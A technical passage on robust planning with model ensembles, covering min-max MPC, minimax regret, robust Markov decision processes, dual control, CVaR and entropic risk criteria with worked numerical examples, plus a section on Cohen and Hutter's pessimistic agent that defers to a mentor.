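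Probabilistic networks make the maximum noisier. If a planner divides 20 particles among five networks, each network's cost is the mean of four particles. If individual particle costs have a standard deviation of 10, each mean has a standard error of 5. Even when all five networks agree on a plan's true mean cost, the highest of the five estimates is on average about 5.8 too high. The planner then penalises plans for aleatoric uncertainty, which the worst-case cost was supposed to average out. With 100 particles per network, the overestimate drops to about 1.2, but the planner needs 25 times as many rollouts.

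### The weights behind a worst-case plan

Multiplicative weights can find a worst-case plan by solving nothing but expected-cost problems. This works because of a duality between the two objectives. A weighted average of several numbers is never above the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on that number. The worst-case cost of a plan is therefore also the highest weighted average that any choice of weights w can produce. If every J_i is convex and the allowed plans form a convex set, then, under mild technical conditions, the order of the two optimisations doesn't matter:

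min_u max_w Σ w_i J_i(u) = max_w min_u Σ w_i J_i(u)

The left side is the worst-case problem. On the right, someone first chooses the weights that make the lowest expected cost the planner can achieve as high as possible, and the planner then minimises the expected cost under those weights. Statisticians call such weights "least favourable".

In the three-model example, let w be the weight on model 3, with the remaining 1 − w on models 1 and 2 together. The weighted average is lowest at u = 3w, where it equals 9w(1 − w):

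| Weight on model 3 | Plan with the lowest weighted average | Its weighted average cost | Its worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The least favourable weights put half on model 3 and half on models 1 and 2 together, and the expected-cost plan for these weights is u = 1.5. The split between models 1 and 2 doesn't matter, because they are identical. This is also why adding duplicates of a model didn't change the worst-case plan earlier.

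The table also shows when a planner can stop. For any weights, the lowest weighted average cost of any plan is a lower bound on the best achievable worst-case cost, and the worst-case cost of any plan already found is an upper bound. After one round with equal weights, these bounds are 2 and 4. When the bounds meet, the plan that gives the upper bound is optimal. The alternating procedure does not provide this test for when to stop.

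Models whose cost at the worst-case plan is below the maximum get a weight of zero, and if the costs are convex, the planner could drop these models without changing its choice. For a plan made of d numbers, at most d + 1 models need a positive weight. A pendulum plan with 16 torques therefore depends on at most 17 models in an ensemble of thirty, whereas averaging uses all thirty.

### Costs that are not convex

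Suppose two corridors lead to a robot's goal. In model A, the right corridor has a slippery floor and a cost of 10, while the left has a cost of 0. In model B, the left corridor is the slippery one and the costs are swapped. A long detour has a cost of 6 in both models. The detour therefore has the lowest worst-case cost, 6 compared with 10 for either corridor.

No choice of weights gives the detour the lowest average cost. With a weight w on model A, the left corridor costs 10(1 − w) and the right one 10w, and one of these is always 5 or less. A planner that only adjusts weights will switch between the corridors and never choose the detour. Averaging its plans doesn't work either, because a path halfway between the two corridors runs into a wall. A sampling planner that compares each plan's highest cost under any model will choose the detour if the detour is among its samples.

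Choosing between the corridors by coin toss has an expected cost of 5 under each model, which is lower than the detour's 6. Randomising restores the duality if only the expected cost under each model matters. But the robot still slips half the time, and anyone who chose the worst-case rule to avoid slipping would probably prefer the detour.

Convexity holds when each model is linear in the actions and the cost is a convex function of states and actions, but it fails for most neural networks. The models of Morton and colleagues are linear in their hidden variables, but their decoder isn't, so their costs may not be convex.

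Azhmyakov and colleagues restate a weaker result, the robust maximum principle, which doesn't require convexity. Under this principle, every optimal worst-case control has an associated set of non-negative weights on the models, which can be positive only for models whose cost equals the maximum. The control satisfies the necessary conditions for minimising the weighted average cost, but these aren't sufficient, so it may not minimise that average. For linear models with quadratic costs, they also derive the control from a single matrix equation, which stacks the models as in the search for the lowest expected cost and adds the weights. Someone who has already programmed that search could therefore use it for the worst case by adding an outer loop to find the right weights.

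### From Wald's rule to min-max control

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case rule for decisions in general, in work published between 1939 and 1950. The rule picks the decision whose worst outcome is least bad, as if an opponent would see the decision and then choose the most damaging state of the world. It is called "maximin" when the outcomes are gains and "minimax" or "min-max" when they are costs.

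Control engineers used this rule in MPC long before anyone planned with neural networks. In *Robust Model Predictive Control*, Campo and Morari (1987) minimised the worst-case tracking error, the distance between a system's output and its target, over a family of linear systems. They showed that for a common kind of uncertainty the problem becomes a linear program, that is, one with a linear objective and linear inequalities. The bound t introduced above makes this possible. A linear system's predicted output is a linear function of its inputs, so keeping it within t of the target takes two linear inequalities per time step, one limiting how far it can rise above the target and one how far it can fall below.

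The difficulty is that the number of inequalities can be large, as Papavasiliou and Allwright (1992) note in *On linear programming and robust model-predictive control using impulse-responses*. If each of q uncertain parameters can lie anywhere in an interval, the worst case is at one of the 2^q combinations of interval endpoints. Twenty parameters give more than a million combinations. An ensemble of thirty linear models with a horizon of 16 steps would need 960 inequalities, but it covers only thirty points in the parameter range.

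Later work tried to reduce the computation. *Robust constrained model predictive control using linear matrix inequalities* (1996) minimises an upper bound on the worst-case cost instead of the cost itself, which makes the problem convex and solvable by standard methods. Vandenberghe, Boyd and Nouralishahi (2002), in *Robust Linear Programming and Optimal Control*, developed an efficient method for minimising the peak tracking error. Ramírez, Alamo and colleagues (2006), in *Min-Max MPC based on a computationally efficient upper bound*, still described computation as a limit on the use of min-max MPC in industry.

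Most of these planners, like the ensemble planners described so far, commit to one action sequence for all cases. *Feedback min-max model predictive control* calls this the "open-loop" form and contrasts it with a feedback form, in which later actions can depend on new measurements. Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, note that the single sequence keeps the system within its limits even in the worst case but can be overly conservative. The feedback form is harder to compute, though having a finite list of models helps. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that dynamic programming can compute the best worst-case controller for a linear system if its unknown parameters come from a finite set.

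*Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (Morimoto and Atkeson, 2002) gives DDP a worst-case version by adding a disturbance w_t to the dynamics at every time step. The backward pass jointly computes a change of action that lowers the cost and a change of disturbance that raises it. To keep the disturbances finite, the objective subtracts a penalty that grows with their square, and a smaller penalty gives a more cautious controller. Because the total is still a sum over time steps, DDP can work backwards through it as usual. However, the disturbance can change at every step, whereas the worst-case cost over an ensemble fixes one model for the whole rollout.

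Morimoto and Atkeson tested the method on a simulated two-legged robot about 40 cm tall. When the model was accurate, the minimax controller used about 9 per cent more control effort (the average squared torque) than standard DDP. They then added joint friction that the model left out. With a small amount of friction, both controllers kept the robot walking. With three times as much, the robot fell after 24 steps under standard DDP and after 49 under a hand-tuned controller, but under the minimax controller it was still walking when the trial ended at 1,000 steps. This is a single simulated robot with parameters tuned for good results, but the gain in walking time is very large for such a small loss of efficiency. The robot also stayed up long enough to collect data about the missing friction. Morimoto and Atkeson used these data to learn a correction to the model, then redesigned the controller,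 which reduced its control effort by about a third.

Robotics researchers were also planning with explicit lists of models before deep learning became dominant. Atkeson (2012), in *Efficient robust policy optimization*, designed a single control law for several models at once, and the models could differ in structure. He argued that giving examples of what a model might be missing is easier for designers than simulating random disturbances, and works better. Whitman, in *Robust Force-Controlled Walking on the Sarcos Humanoid Robot*, developed a multiple-model version of dynamic programming for a humanoid whose real behaviour differed significantly from its model. A planner with a list of models can also minimise the average cost instead of the maximum, as the ten-model planner of Mordatch and colleagues did.

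### Planning without defensible weights

The staircase example shows why someone might want a rule that needs no probabilities. If p is the probability that the robot falls, the expected cost of the fast route is 10 + 290p, which exceeds the slow route's cost of 20 when p is above 3.45 per cent. Equal weights on thirty models put p at 3.33 per cent, so the averaging planner takes the fast route. That estimate can't be justified to a tenth of a percentage point, because it is the fraction of networks that predict a fall, which depends on how the networks were initialised and how many were trained.

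The worst-case rule needs only the list of models. Unlike averaging, it also guarantees that if the real system behaves like any one of them, the plan's real cost won't exceed its worst-case cost.

A Bayesian, who represents uncertainty by probabilities and minimises expected cost, can reply that the worst-case planner also uses weights. Under convexity, its plan minimises expected cost for the least favourable weights, which depend on the cost function rather than on evidence. Suppose that in the three-model example a miss in the direction model 3 predicts becomes four times as costly. The costs between 0 and 3 are then u², u² and 4(u−3)². The worst-case plan sensibly moves from 1.5 to 2, but the least favourable weight on model 3 drops from a half to a third. The planner therefore acts as if model 3 were less likely to be right, even though there is no new evidence about the vehicle.

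The worst-case planner also does not use evidence about which model is right. If new measurements make model 3 a hundred times less likely relative to the others, an expected-cost planner that updates its weights moves from u = 1 to about u = 0.015. The worst-case plan stays at u = 1.5 until someone removes model 3 from the list. Deciding whether model 3 is improbable enough to remove requires a judgement about probabilities, which the worst-case rule was meant to avoid.

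These objections are convincing when there is real evidence about the weights, but less so when the evidence only narrows p to a range. If anything from 1 to 10 per cent is defensible, the expected cost of the fast route is between 12.9 and 39, and the Bayesian has no single answer. One could apply Wald's rule to the range of probabilities instead of the models, which would favour the slow route because the fast route's expected cost could reach 39, rather than because its cost under the worst model is 300. Other compromises include CVaR, which averages over only the worst cases, and minimax regret, which compares each plan with the best one for each model.

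A worst-case planner doesn't need weights for its models, but its user has to justify which models are included, especially the most extreme one, which matters most. Mordatch and colleagues drew the positions of their robot's contact points from a normal distribution around the best estimate. On average, the largest of ten such draws is about 1.5 standard deviations above the estimate, and the largest of a hundred is about 2.5 above it. Drawing more models from the same distribution would therefore make a worst-case planner more cautious, while a planner that minimises average cost would hardly change. Worst-case planning is easier to defend when someone has chosen the models for a reason, such as to represent the lightest and heaviest loads that a robot has to carry.

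## When worst-case plans are too cautious

Even a carefully chosen ensemble can lead to needlessly cautious plans. A heavy load, for example, raises the cost of almost anything a robot does. If the heavy-load model gives the highest cost for every plan, a worst-case planner optimises for heavy loads alone, even if the resulting plan works badly with light ones.

### A model with high costs whatever the plan

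Adding 10 to the third model's cost in the three-model example has this effect. The costs are now u², u² and (u−3)² + 10. No choice of u avoids the extra 10, so it gives no reason to change the plan, and the average cost is still lowest at u = 1. The worst-case plan, however, moves from 1.5 to 3:

| Plan u | Cost under models 1 and 2 | Cost under model 3 | Worst cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
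| 1 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 12.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Compared with u = 1.5, the plan u = 3 lowers the cost by 2.25 if model 3 is right and raises it by 6.75 if models 1 and 2 are right. Smaller additions to model 3's cost also shift the plan, by a sixth of a unit for each unit added, until an addition of 9 brings the plan to model 3's best plan. With larger additions, the other two models have no influence on the plan.

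The last column of the table belongs to a different rule, minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of a plan under model i is the plan's cost minus J_i*, the lowest cost that any plan can achieve under that model. The planner then minimises the highest regret:

min_u max_i [J_i(u) − J_i*]

Model 3's best plan costs 10, so subtracting 10 removes the unavoidable part of its cost. The regrets are u², u² and (u−3)², the same as the original costs, and the choice stays at u = 1.5. To compute regret, the planner first searches under each model separately to find J_i*. It can then use any of the worst-case methods with J_i(u) − J_i* in place of J_i(u).

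Minimax regret still favors the cautious plan when caution can avoid a much higher cost. In the staircase example, the fast route has a regret of 280 under the model that predicts a fall. The slow route has a regret of at most 10, so the rule picks it.

However, minimax regret is again vulnerable to model exploitation, because each J_i* comes from a search under a single model. Suppose a road costs 30 under all five models in an ensemble. A shortcut through a hedge costs 50 under four of them, but the fifth wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through the hedge at zero cost. The shortcut's average cost is 40 and its worst-case cost is 50, so the robot would take the road under either expected-cost or worst-case planning. But the road's highest regret is 30, under the fifth model, while the shortcut's is only 20, under the other four. With minimax regret, the robot would therefore take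 the shortcut because of one model's error.

Adding a third plan can also reverse the rule's ranking of the first two. Suppose plan A costs 2 under one model and 8 under another, and plan B costs 6 and 5. A's highest regret is 3 and B's is 4, so the planner chooses A. Now add plan C, which costs 10 and 0. The highest regrets become 8 for A, 5 for B and 8 for C, so the planner switches to B. In a sampling planner, the choice between two candidates can therefore depend on which other candidates it draws.

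### An adversary that can switch models

Many worst-case methods let an imaginary adversary pick a new model at every step, whereas the worst-case cost over an ensemble uses one model for the whole rollout. Suppose a route has two stretches, and two models each predict ice on a different one. The stretches cost 10 and 1 under the first model, and 1 and 10 under the second. The route costs 11 under either model, so a planner that minimises the worst-case cost over the ensemble chooses it over a detour that always costs 12. An adversary that can switch models puts ice on both stretches, which raises the route's cost to 20. A planner that guards against this adversary takes the detour, even though neither model predicts that the route will cost more than 11.

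The difference grows with the number of stretches. With five stretches and five models, each with ice in a different place, the route costs 14 under any one model and 50 against an adversary that can switch models between stretches. The models' disagreements add up under such an adversary, but tend to cancel out when the switching is random, as in the TS1 rule of PETS.

Researchers accept this extra caution because it makes dynamic programming possible. They usually study it in Markov decision processes, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only a set P(s, a) of possible probabilities for each state s and action a. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, showed that the usual backward recursion still works if the sets have a property called rectangularity. This means that the adversary's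 choice in one place never limits its choices later. In terms of cost, the recursion is

V_t(s) = min_a max_{p ∈ P(s,a)} E_p[c + V_{t+1}(s′)]

where V_t(s) is the lowest worst-case cost from state s onwards, c is the cost of the current step and s′ is the next state. If the adversary had to stick to one model, the later cost would also depend on which model it had picked, and V would need to keep track of that.

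In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui compare an adversary that must keep the transition probabilities fixed with one that can change them over time. The fixed version suits statistical estimates better but "seems to be hard to solve", so they solve the time-varying version and use its cost as an upper bound on the cost of the fixed one. For the sets of probabilities they recommend, this takes hardly more computation than planning without robustness. With a list of K possible probability vectors for each state and action, it takes K times as much.

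They also prove that if later costs are discounted, the advantage an adversary gains by changing its choices over time shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. This doesn't help on the icy route, because the recursion picks the worst probabilities for each state separately. Even an adversary that never changes its choices can take the ice on the first stretch from one model and the ice on the second from the other.

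Iyengar gives an example in which rectangularity is plainly wrong. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is exactly one in three, but rectangularity lets the adversary choose one proportion for the announcement and another for the reveal. If it chooses 60 blue balls for the announcement and 60 green balls for the reveal, the ball is certain to be red. Reversing these choices lowers the probability of red to one in nine.

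Guarding against this adversary can reduce earnings only moderately. Iyengar tested robust planning on randomly generated problems in which a decision maker chooses when to stop a random process. With sets built for 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were right, and more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. He calls these results preliminary. The worst case also assumes a switching adversary, although the data came from fixed probabilities, so part of the protection may be against something that can't happen.

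Whether switching is realistic depends on the system. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where conditions may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, with data networks, where a message can return to the same node before anything changes. A fixed model makes more sense for a robot that carries an unknown load, because the load stays the same along the route. The answer is less clear for neural networks, because a network may be accurate on one stretch and wrong on the next. The real route could then have ice on both stretches even if no single network predicts ice on both.

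Some methods let the adversary switch models even when the uncertain quantity is fixed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine et al., 2019) trains a controller against the worst of three simulators at every learning update, including on a task where the simulators differ only in pole length. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) proposes a compromise in which one set of uncertain factors determines the probabilities in all states, so the adversary can't choose the worst probabilities for each state separately.

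Ensemble planners that roll out the whole plan under one model at a time don't need rectangularity, because they fix the action sequence in advance. But fixing the sequence makes them cautious in a different way.

### Plans that ignore future measurements

Suppose nobody has recorded which way round a motor is wired. An action u moves a cart by u in one direction or the other:

x′ = x + su

Here s is either +1 or −1. The cart starts at x = 10, and the cost is the square of its final distance from zero, plus 0.1u² for the effort of each action u. For a plan with one action, the cost is (10 + su)² + 0.1u². The average over the two models is 100 + 1.1u², and the worst case is 100 + 20|u| + 1.1u². Both are lowest at u = 0. Longer action sequences don't help, because any sequence that moves the cart towards zero under one model moves it away under the other. The planner therefore does nothing,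 at a cost of 100.

A plan that can react to measurements does far better. If the first action is 0.1, the cart moves to 10.1 or 9.9, which reveals s. The second action can then cover ten elevenths of the remaining distance in the right direction, which best balances distance against effort. The total cost is at most 9.3. If the position sensor is noisy, the test action has to be large enough to stand out from the noise, but the total cost can still be much lower than that of doing nothing.

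Replanning doesn't solve the problem. After an action of zero, the cart is still at 10, as both models predicted. The measurement provides no evidence about s, so the planner faces the same problem and again does nothing. Replanning corrects drift away from the predicted rollout, and here the cart never drifts. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by keeping the old plan while the state stays close to the prediction, with a stricter limit when small changes have large effects. On a real robot arm, this method succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 when replanning at every step, and needed over 80 per cent fewer model queries.

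A planner that minimizes average cost can resolve the networks' disagreement by accident. An ensemble of five networks can't split evenly, so suppose that three predict s = +1 and two predict s = −1. With one action, the average cost is lowest at u = −1.8. The planner moves the cart to lower the expected cost, and the result shows which networks are right. The worst-case planner chooses u = 0 unless all five networks agree.

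Min-max plans can also be too cautious when the controller does learn something. *Decentralized Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Power System Oscillation Damping* (2019) explains that they ignore the feedback from replanning. As a result, the first action may guard against problems that a later action could easily correct.

*Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems* (Scokaert and Mayne, 1998) addressed this by including future feedback in the optimisation. The planner computes a tree instead of one action sequence, and each branch has its own later actions for one possible course of events. Two branches must share their actions until their measurements differ, because otherwise the plan would rely on information the controller doesn't yet have. This improved performance over standard MPC and solved the problem that sometimes no single sequence satisfies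 the constraints in every case.

The size of the tree is the main difficulty. If any of five disturbances can occur at each of ten steps, the tree has nearly ten million branches. If an ensemble has five deterministic models and the real system follows one of them throughout, the tree has at most five branches, however long the horizon.

For disturbances, an alternative that takes less computation is to plan a simple rule for future actions, such as a fixed sequence plus a correction proportional to past disturbances. According to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, this gives a convex problem for linear systems, though one with more variables to optimise. Optimising the corrections as a function of the state instead makes the problem highly non-convex. The convex version is for disturbances added to a known system, so it doesn't apply to the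 motor example, where the unknown s multiplies the action.

Phiquepal and Toussaint use trees to plan for a car approaching a pedestrian who may or may not cross the road. A single worst-case sequence has to brake for every pedestrian. Their planner instead finds a shared first part that splits into two branches, one in which the car stops and one in which it drives on. Both branches must be safe, but the objective weights their costs by probability, so an unlikely crossing has less influence on the shared part. To reduce computation time, the MPC version assumes that the uncertainty disappears after a set time and optimises the branches in parallel.

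That assumption is reasonable for a pedestrian, whose intention soon becomes clear whatever the car does, but it would fail for the motor. If the planner assumes that s will be known after the first step, testing s has no benefit in its plan, so its best first action is zero, with a predicted cost of 9.1. At the next step it again assumes that s will be known one step later and again chooses zero, so the cart stays at 10 and the predicted cost stays at 9.1.

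Phiquepal and Toussaint's other planner can choose actions for the information they provide. In one task, the robot must stack blocks in a given colour order but can't see the colours at first. The plan is a tree that includes actions to look at the blocks and branches according to what the robot finds. Because the tree covers every possibility, this planner suits problems with a moderate number of hypotheses.

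### Controllers that test the system

In control engineering, dual control is the problem of choosing actions both for their immediate effect and for what they reveal. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced it around 1960. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that computing the best dual controller is intractable in general, and *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control* (2023) reports the same difficulty for most worst-case versions.

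Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, gets around this by settling for a bound on the cost instead of the exact optimum. The real system is one of N known linear models, plus a disturbance w_t at each step. An adversary chooses the model once and the disturbances as it goes along, and tries to maximise

Σ (state cost + effort cost − γ²|w_t|²)

The last term penalizes the adversary for using a model that fits the data badly. With such a model, the adversary has to attribute the recorded movements to disturbances, and the penalty is γ² times their squared size. This penalty grows as more movements are recorded, so the model becomes less and less useful to the adversary.

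At every step, the resulting controller adds up each model's squared prediction errors over all the data, then applies the feedback law designed for the model with the smallest total. In the motor example, suppose this law moves the cart by 60 per cent of its distance from zero. With no data, the controller arbitrarily assumes s = +1 and applies u = −6. If s is +1, the cart moves from 10 to 4. If s is −1, it moves to 16, but the data now fit s = −1, and the next two actions bring the cart to 6.4 and then 2.6.

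Rantzer demonstrates the method on a double integrator, a system in which the input sets an object's acceleration, with the sign of the input unknown. The adaptive controller can stabilise this system for both signs, which no linear feedback law can do. For an object at rest one unit from its target, the guaranteed bound on the adversary's total is about 75 when the sign is unknown, compared with 6.3 when it is known. These are upper limits, and typical costs may be much lower. In a simulation where the sign flipped after ten steps, the controller took longer to adapt the second time because the old data still supported the old sign.

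*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) extends the approach from a finite list to a continuous range of input effects, for systems with a single input. When the data are insufficient, the new controller makes its test action partly random. In the motor example, a fixed test action of size 2 gives a worst-case squared distance of 12² = 144 after the move. If a coin toss decides the direction, the expected squared distance is 104 under either sign. In one simulation, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploration was not yet worthwhile, then made one random move and quickly learned the unknown values. Doing nothing can therefore be the right choice, provided the controller has weighed it against the value of a test.

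These guarantees apply to linear systems whose state the controller can measure. In the 2020 version, the bound also provides some robustness to dynamics that the models leave out. Neural-network ensembles have no comparable guarantee, although it is easy to rank their models by accumulated prediction error in the same way.

### Caution as a safety property

Testing makes sense for the cart because a wrong move does little harm. If a wrong move could send a robot down a staircase, even one test might be too dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, treat caution as the goal for such cases. They define an idealised learning agent that should avoid disasters its designers never thought to describe.

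The agent starts with prior probabilities for a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. At every step, it selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, for example 95 per cent. It then finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models, or equivalently the lowest worst-case expected cost. The policy can react to future observations, and the worst case uses a single model for the whole future, so neither fixed action sequences nor switching between models makes the agent more cautious.

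The agent can also defer to a mentor, either a human or an existing safe controller. It does so when the mentor seems likely to do considerably better than the agent's own worst-case estimate, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. If a model predicts disaster whatever the agent does, an ordinary worst-case planner would rate all its options equally, but this agent asks the mentor for help.

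The safety theorem concerns any event E, such as a particular kind of catastrophe, that has not yet happened. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, at any point in its life:

probability ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E

Here w_E is the prior probability of a world-model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w_E is one in a million, reducing the risk to at most 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999999.

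The proof relies on the special model and the true model making identical predictions until E happens, so no evidence before then can change the ratio of their probabilities. The true model's probability may fall for a while, but it is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. So if β is close enough to 1, the special model very probably stays among those the agent considers. Any policy that would cause E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another policy or asks the mentor.

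The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent's models must include both the true world and the special model for E. Cohen and Hutter ensure the latter by including every model that a computer could run within certain limits on time and memory. A computer must be able to recognise E within similar limits, although the designers don't have to know how to describe it. The theorem also covers only first occurrences that the agent causes. If the mentor causes a catastrophe, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it.

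Cohen and Hutter show that, despite this caution, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability that the agent asks for help approaches zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

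The theorem doesn't limit how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that bounds on the total loss are impossible in general environments, because some contain traps from which no agent can recover. The agent also takes far too much computation to run unless its set of models is very simple. In a forum post with the same title (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that he was unsure how useful it would be at a level of pessimism that made people confident in its safety. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that such an agent might always defer to its mentor. The theory rules this out in the limit, but the agent could still always defer over any period that matters in practice.

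Cohen (2023) nevertheless concluded in his doctoral thesis that pessimism is a viable route to safe artificial agents if the agents can measure their epistemic uncertainty well. A small ensemble falls far short of that condition. The theorem requires a model for each possible catastrophe, and five networks trained on the same data may all fail to predict the same danger.

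## Criteria between the average and the worst case

Averaging gives every model the same weight, while worst-case planning can put all the weight on the model with the highest cost. Several criteria between these extremes let the weights shift towards models that predict high costs, but limit the shift.

### CVaR: a cap on each model's weight

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a plan at level α is its average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. With thirty equally weighted models and α = 0.1, it is the average of the three highest costs. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, give a general definition that also works when kα isn't a whole number. For an ensemble it reads:

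CVaR_α(u) = min_q [ q + (1/(kα)) Σ max(J_i(u) − q, 0) ]

The best q is a threshold that separates the worst cases from the rest. A planner can search for q and u together.

At α = 1, CVaR is the mean. It rises towards the maximum as α shrinks, and with k models it reaches the maximum at α = 1/k, where the worst fraction contains only one model. With five models, α = 0.05 therefore gives the same value as α = 0.2.

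CVaR is also the highest weighted average cost when no model's weight may exceed 1/(kα). In the three-model example, where the costs are u², u² and (u−3)², this caps the weight on model 3 at 1/(3α). With weight w on model 3, the weighted average cost is lowest at u = 3w, so the planner chooses u = 1/α for α between 2/3 and 1. At α = 2/3 the plan is u = 1.5, where all three costs are equal, and lower values of α give the same plan.

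The cap limits the influence of a model that predicts high costs for every plan. Adding 10 to model 3's cost moved the worst-case plan from 1.5 to 3. With α = 0.8, the plan is 1.25 with or without the extra 10, because model 3 already has as much weight as the cap allows. In the staircase example, the fast route has an average cost of 19.7 and a worst-case cost of 300. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 107, so the planner would accept a slow route with a cost up to that amount.

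The "cases" can be models or random outcomes, and the choice determines which uncertainty CVaR guards against. Suppose that for one plan, ten models each predict a 10 per cent chance that a gust will cause damage costing 100. For a second plan, nine models predict no damage and one predicts the same damage with certainty. Both plans have an expected cost of 10. If the planner pools simulated outcomes from all the models, both have a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1. If it first averages the outcomes within each model, the first plan has a CVaR of 10 and the second 100, so only this method isolates epistemic uncertainty.

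CVaR over random outcomes also gives some protection against model errors. Chow and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process, CVaR equals the expected cost against an adversary that can multiply transition probabilities by factors whose product along any trajectory is at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make one event ten times as likely, or two successive events about 3.2 times as likely each. This adversary is weaker than one that can choose the worst model afresh at every step, and it can't cause an event that has zero probability under the original model.

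Replanning with CVaR can lead to inconsistent decisions. Suppose a robot accepts only plans whose CVaR at α = 2/3 is zero or less, and after one step it will learn which of two equally likely situations it is in. In one situation the plan costs 0. In the other it costs 10, −10 or −10 with equal probability. The CVaR is 0 in both situations, so the robot would accept the plan after the step whatever it learned, but before the step the CVaR is 2.5, so the robot rejects the plan.

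Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, describe this problem and recommend assessing risk one step at a time, with each assessment including the risk of later steps. This removes the inconsistency but makes the result harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues add that this approach is very conservative, because the worst can happen at every step.

### A CVaR limit on collisions

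A planner can minimise the average cost and use CVaR only to limit danger. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) does this with sampled scenarios. In one task, a simulated drone with an uncertain load flies past three obstacles of uncertain shape. Each scenario fixes the drone's mass, the obstacles and a sequence of random disturbances. The planner searches for one control sequence, combined with a fixed feedback law, that minimises average effort over 50 scenarios.

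For each scenario, let Z be the greatest depth to which the drone enters an obstacle at any time, or a negative number if it stays clear. The planner requires the CVaR of Z to be zero or less. This guarantees that the probability of a collision is at most α, provided that the scenarios represent the real uncertainty well. Lew and colleagues tested the plans on 10,000 new scenarios and reported medians over 30 repetitions:

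| Level α | Scenarios with a collision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 76.6 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 54.0 |
| 20% | 8.4% | 48.3 |
| 30% | 11.7% | 46.0 |
| Planner that ignores uncertainty | 73.8% | 31.4 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 10 per cent saves far more effort than raising it from 20 to 30. An older method that approximates the uncertainty with Gaussians was more cautious at every level, and its plans had a higher cost at most levels. At 5 per cent, however, it had fewer collisions (1.3 per cent) and a lower cost (69.9).

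The number of scenarios limits how small α can usefully be. With 50 scenarios, any α up to 2 per cent requires the plan to be safe in all of them. This is why the results at 1 and 2 per cent were almost the same in a second task, in which a car meets a pedestrian. The violation rates were 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, and the costs were 56.3 and 56.1.

This planner guards against uncertain dynamics, random disturbances and uncertain surroundings together. It doesn't distinguish a heavy load, which would affect every flight, from a gust that affects only one.

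### The entropic criterion

The entropic criterion replaces the cap on weights with a smooth function of cost:

E_θ(u) = (1/θ) log [ (1/k) Σ exp(θ J_i(u)) ]

The entropic risk measure approaches the ensemble's mean cost as its parameter θ approaches zero, and the maximum cost as θ grows without limit (*Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control*, 2025). For small θ, it is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. It differs from the log-sum-exp function used in the worst-case search only by a constant, so minimizing either one gives the same plans.

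The entropic criterion weights each model in proportion to exp(θJ_i), so the weights depend on the size of the predicted costs as well as their rank. In the three-model example with θ = 1, adding 10 to model 3's cost moves the plan from 1.41 to 2.69. With CVaR at α = 0.7, the plan is 1.43 with or without the extra cost. The entropic criterion therefore suits cases where a predicted catastrophe should count for much more than a minor problem, but it is also more sensitive to an implausibly high prediction from one model.

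The entropic criterion also depends on the units of cost. Majumdar and Pavone argue that doubling every cost should double the measured risk, which is true of CVaR but not of the entropic criterion. If costs double, the planner has to halve the entropic criterion's risk parameter θ to keep the same plan.

Small ensembles tend to underestimate the entropic value. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) explains that an estimate from samples is on average below the true value, because of the logarithm. The effect can be large when disasters are rare. Suppose one in thirty of the networks that training could produce predicts the fall down the staircase. An ensemble of five has an 84 per cent chance of including none of them, in which case it gives the fast route a value of 10, whatever θ is.

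### Mean plus standard deviation

A third criterion adds β standard deviations of the k costs to their mean. It is easy to compute, but it can select a plan that costs more than another under every model. For example, with β = 1.5 and two models, a plan with costs 10.5 and 11 has a mean of 10.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its score is 11.125. A plan with costs 0 and 10 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so its score is 12.5. The planner chooses the first plan, although the second has a lower cost under both models.

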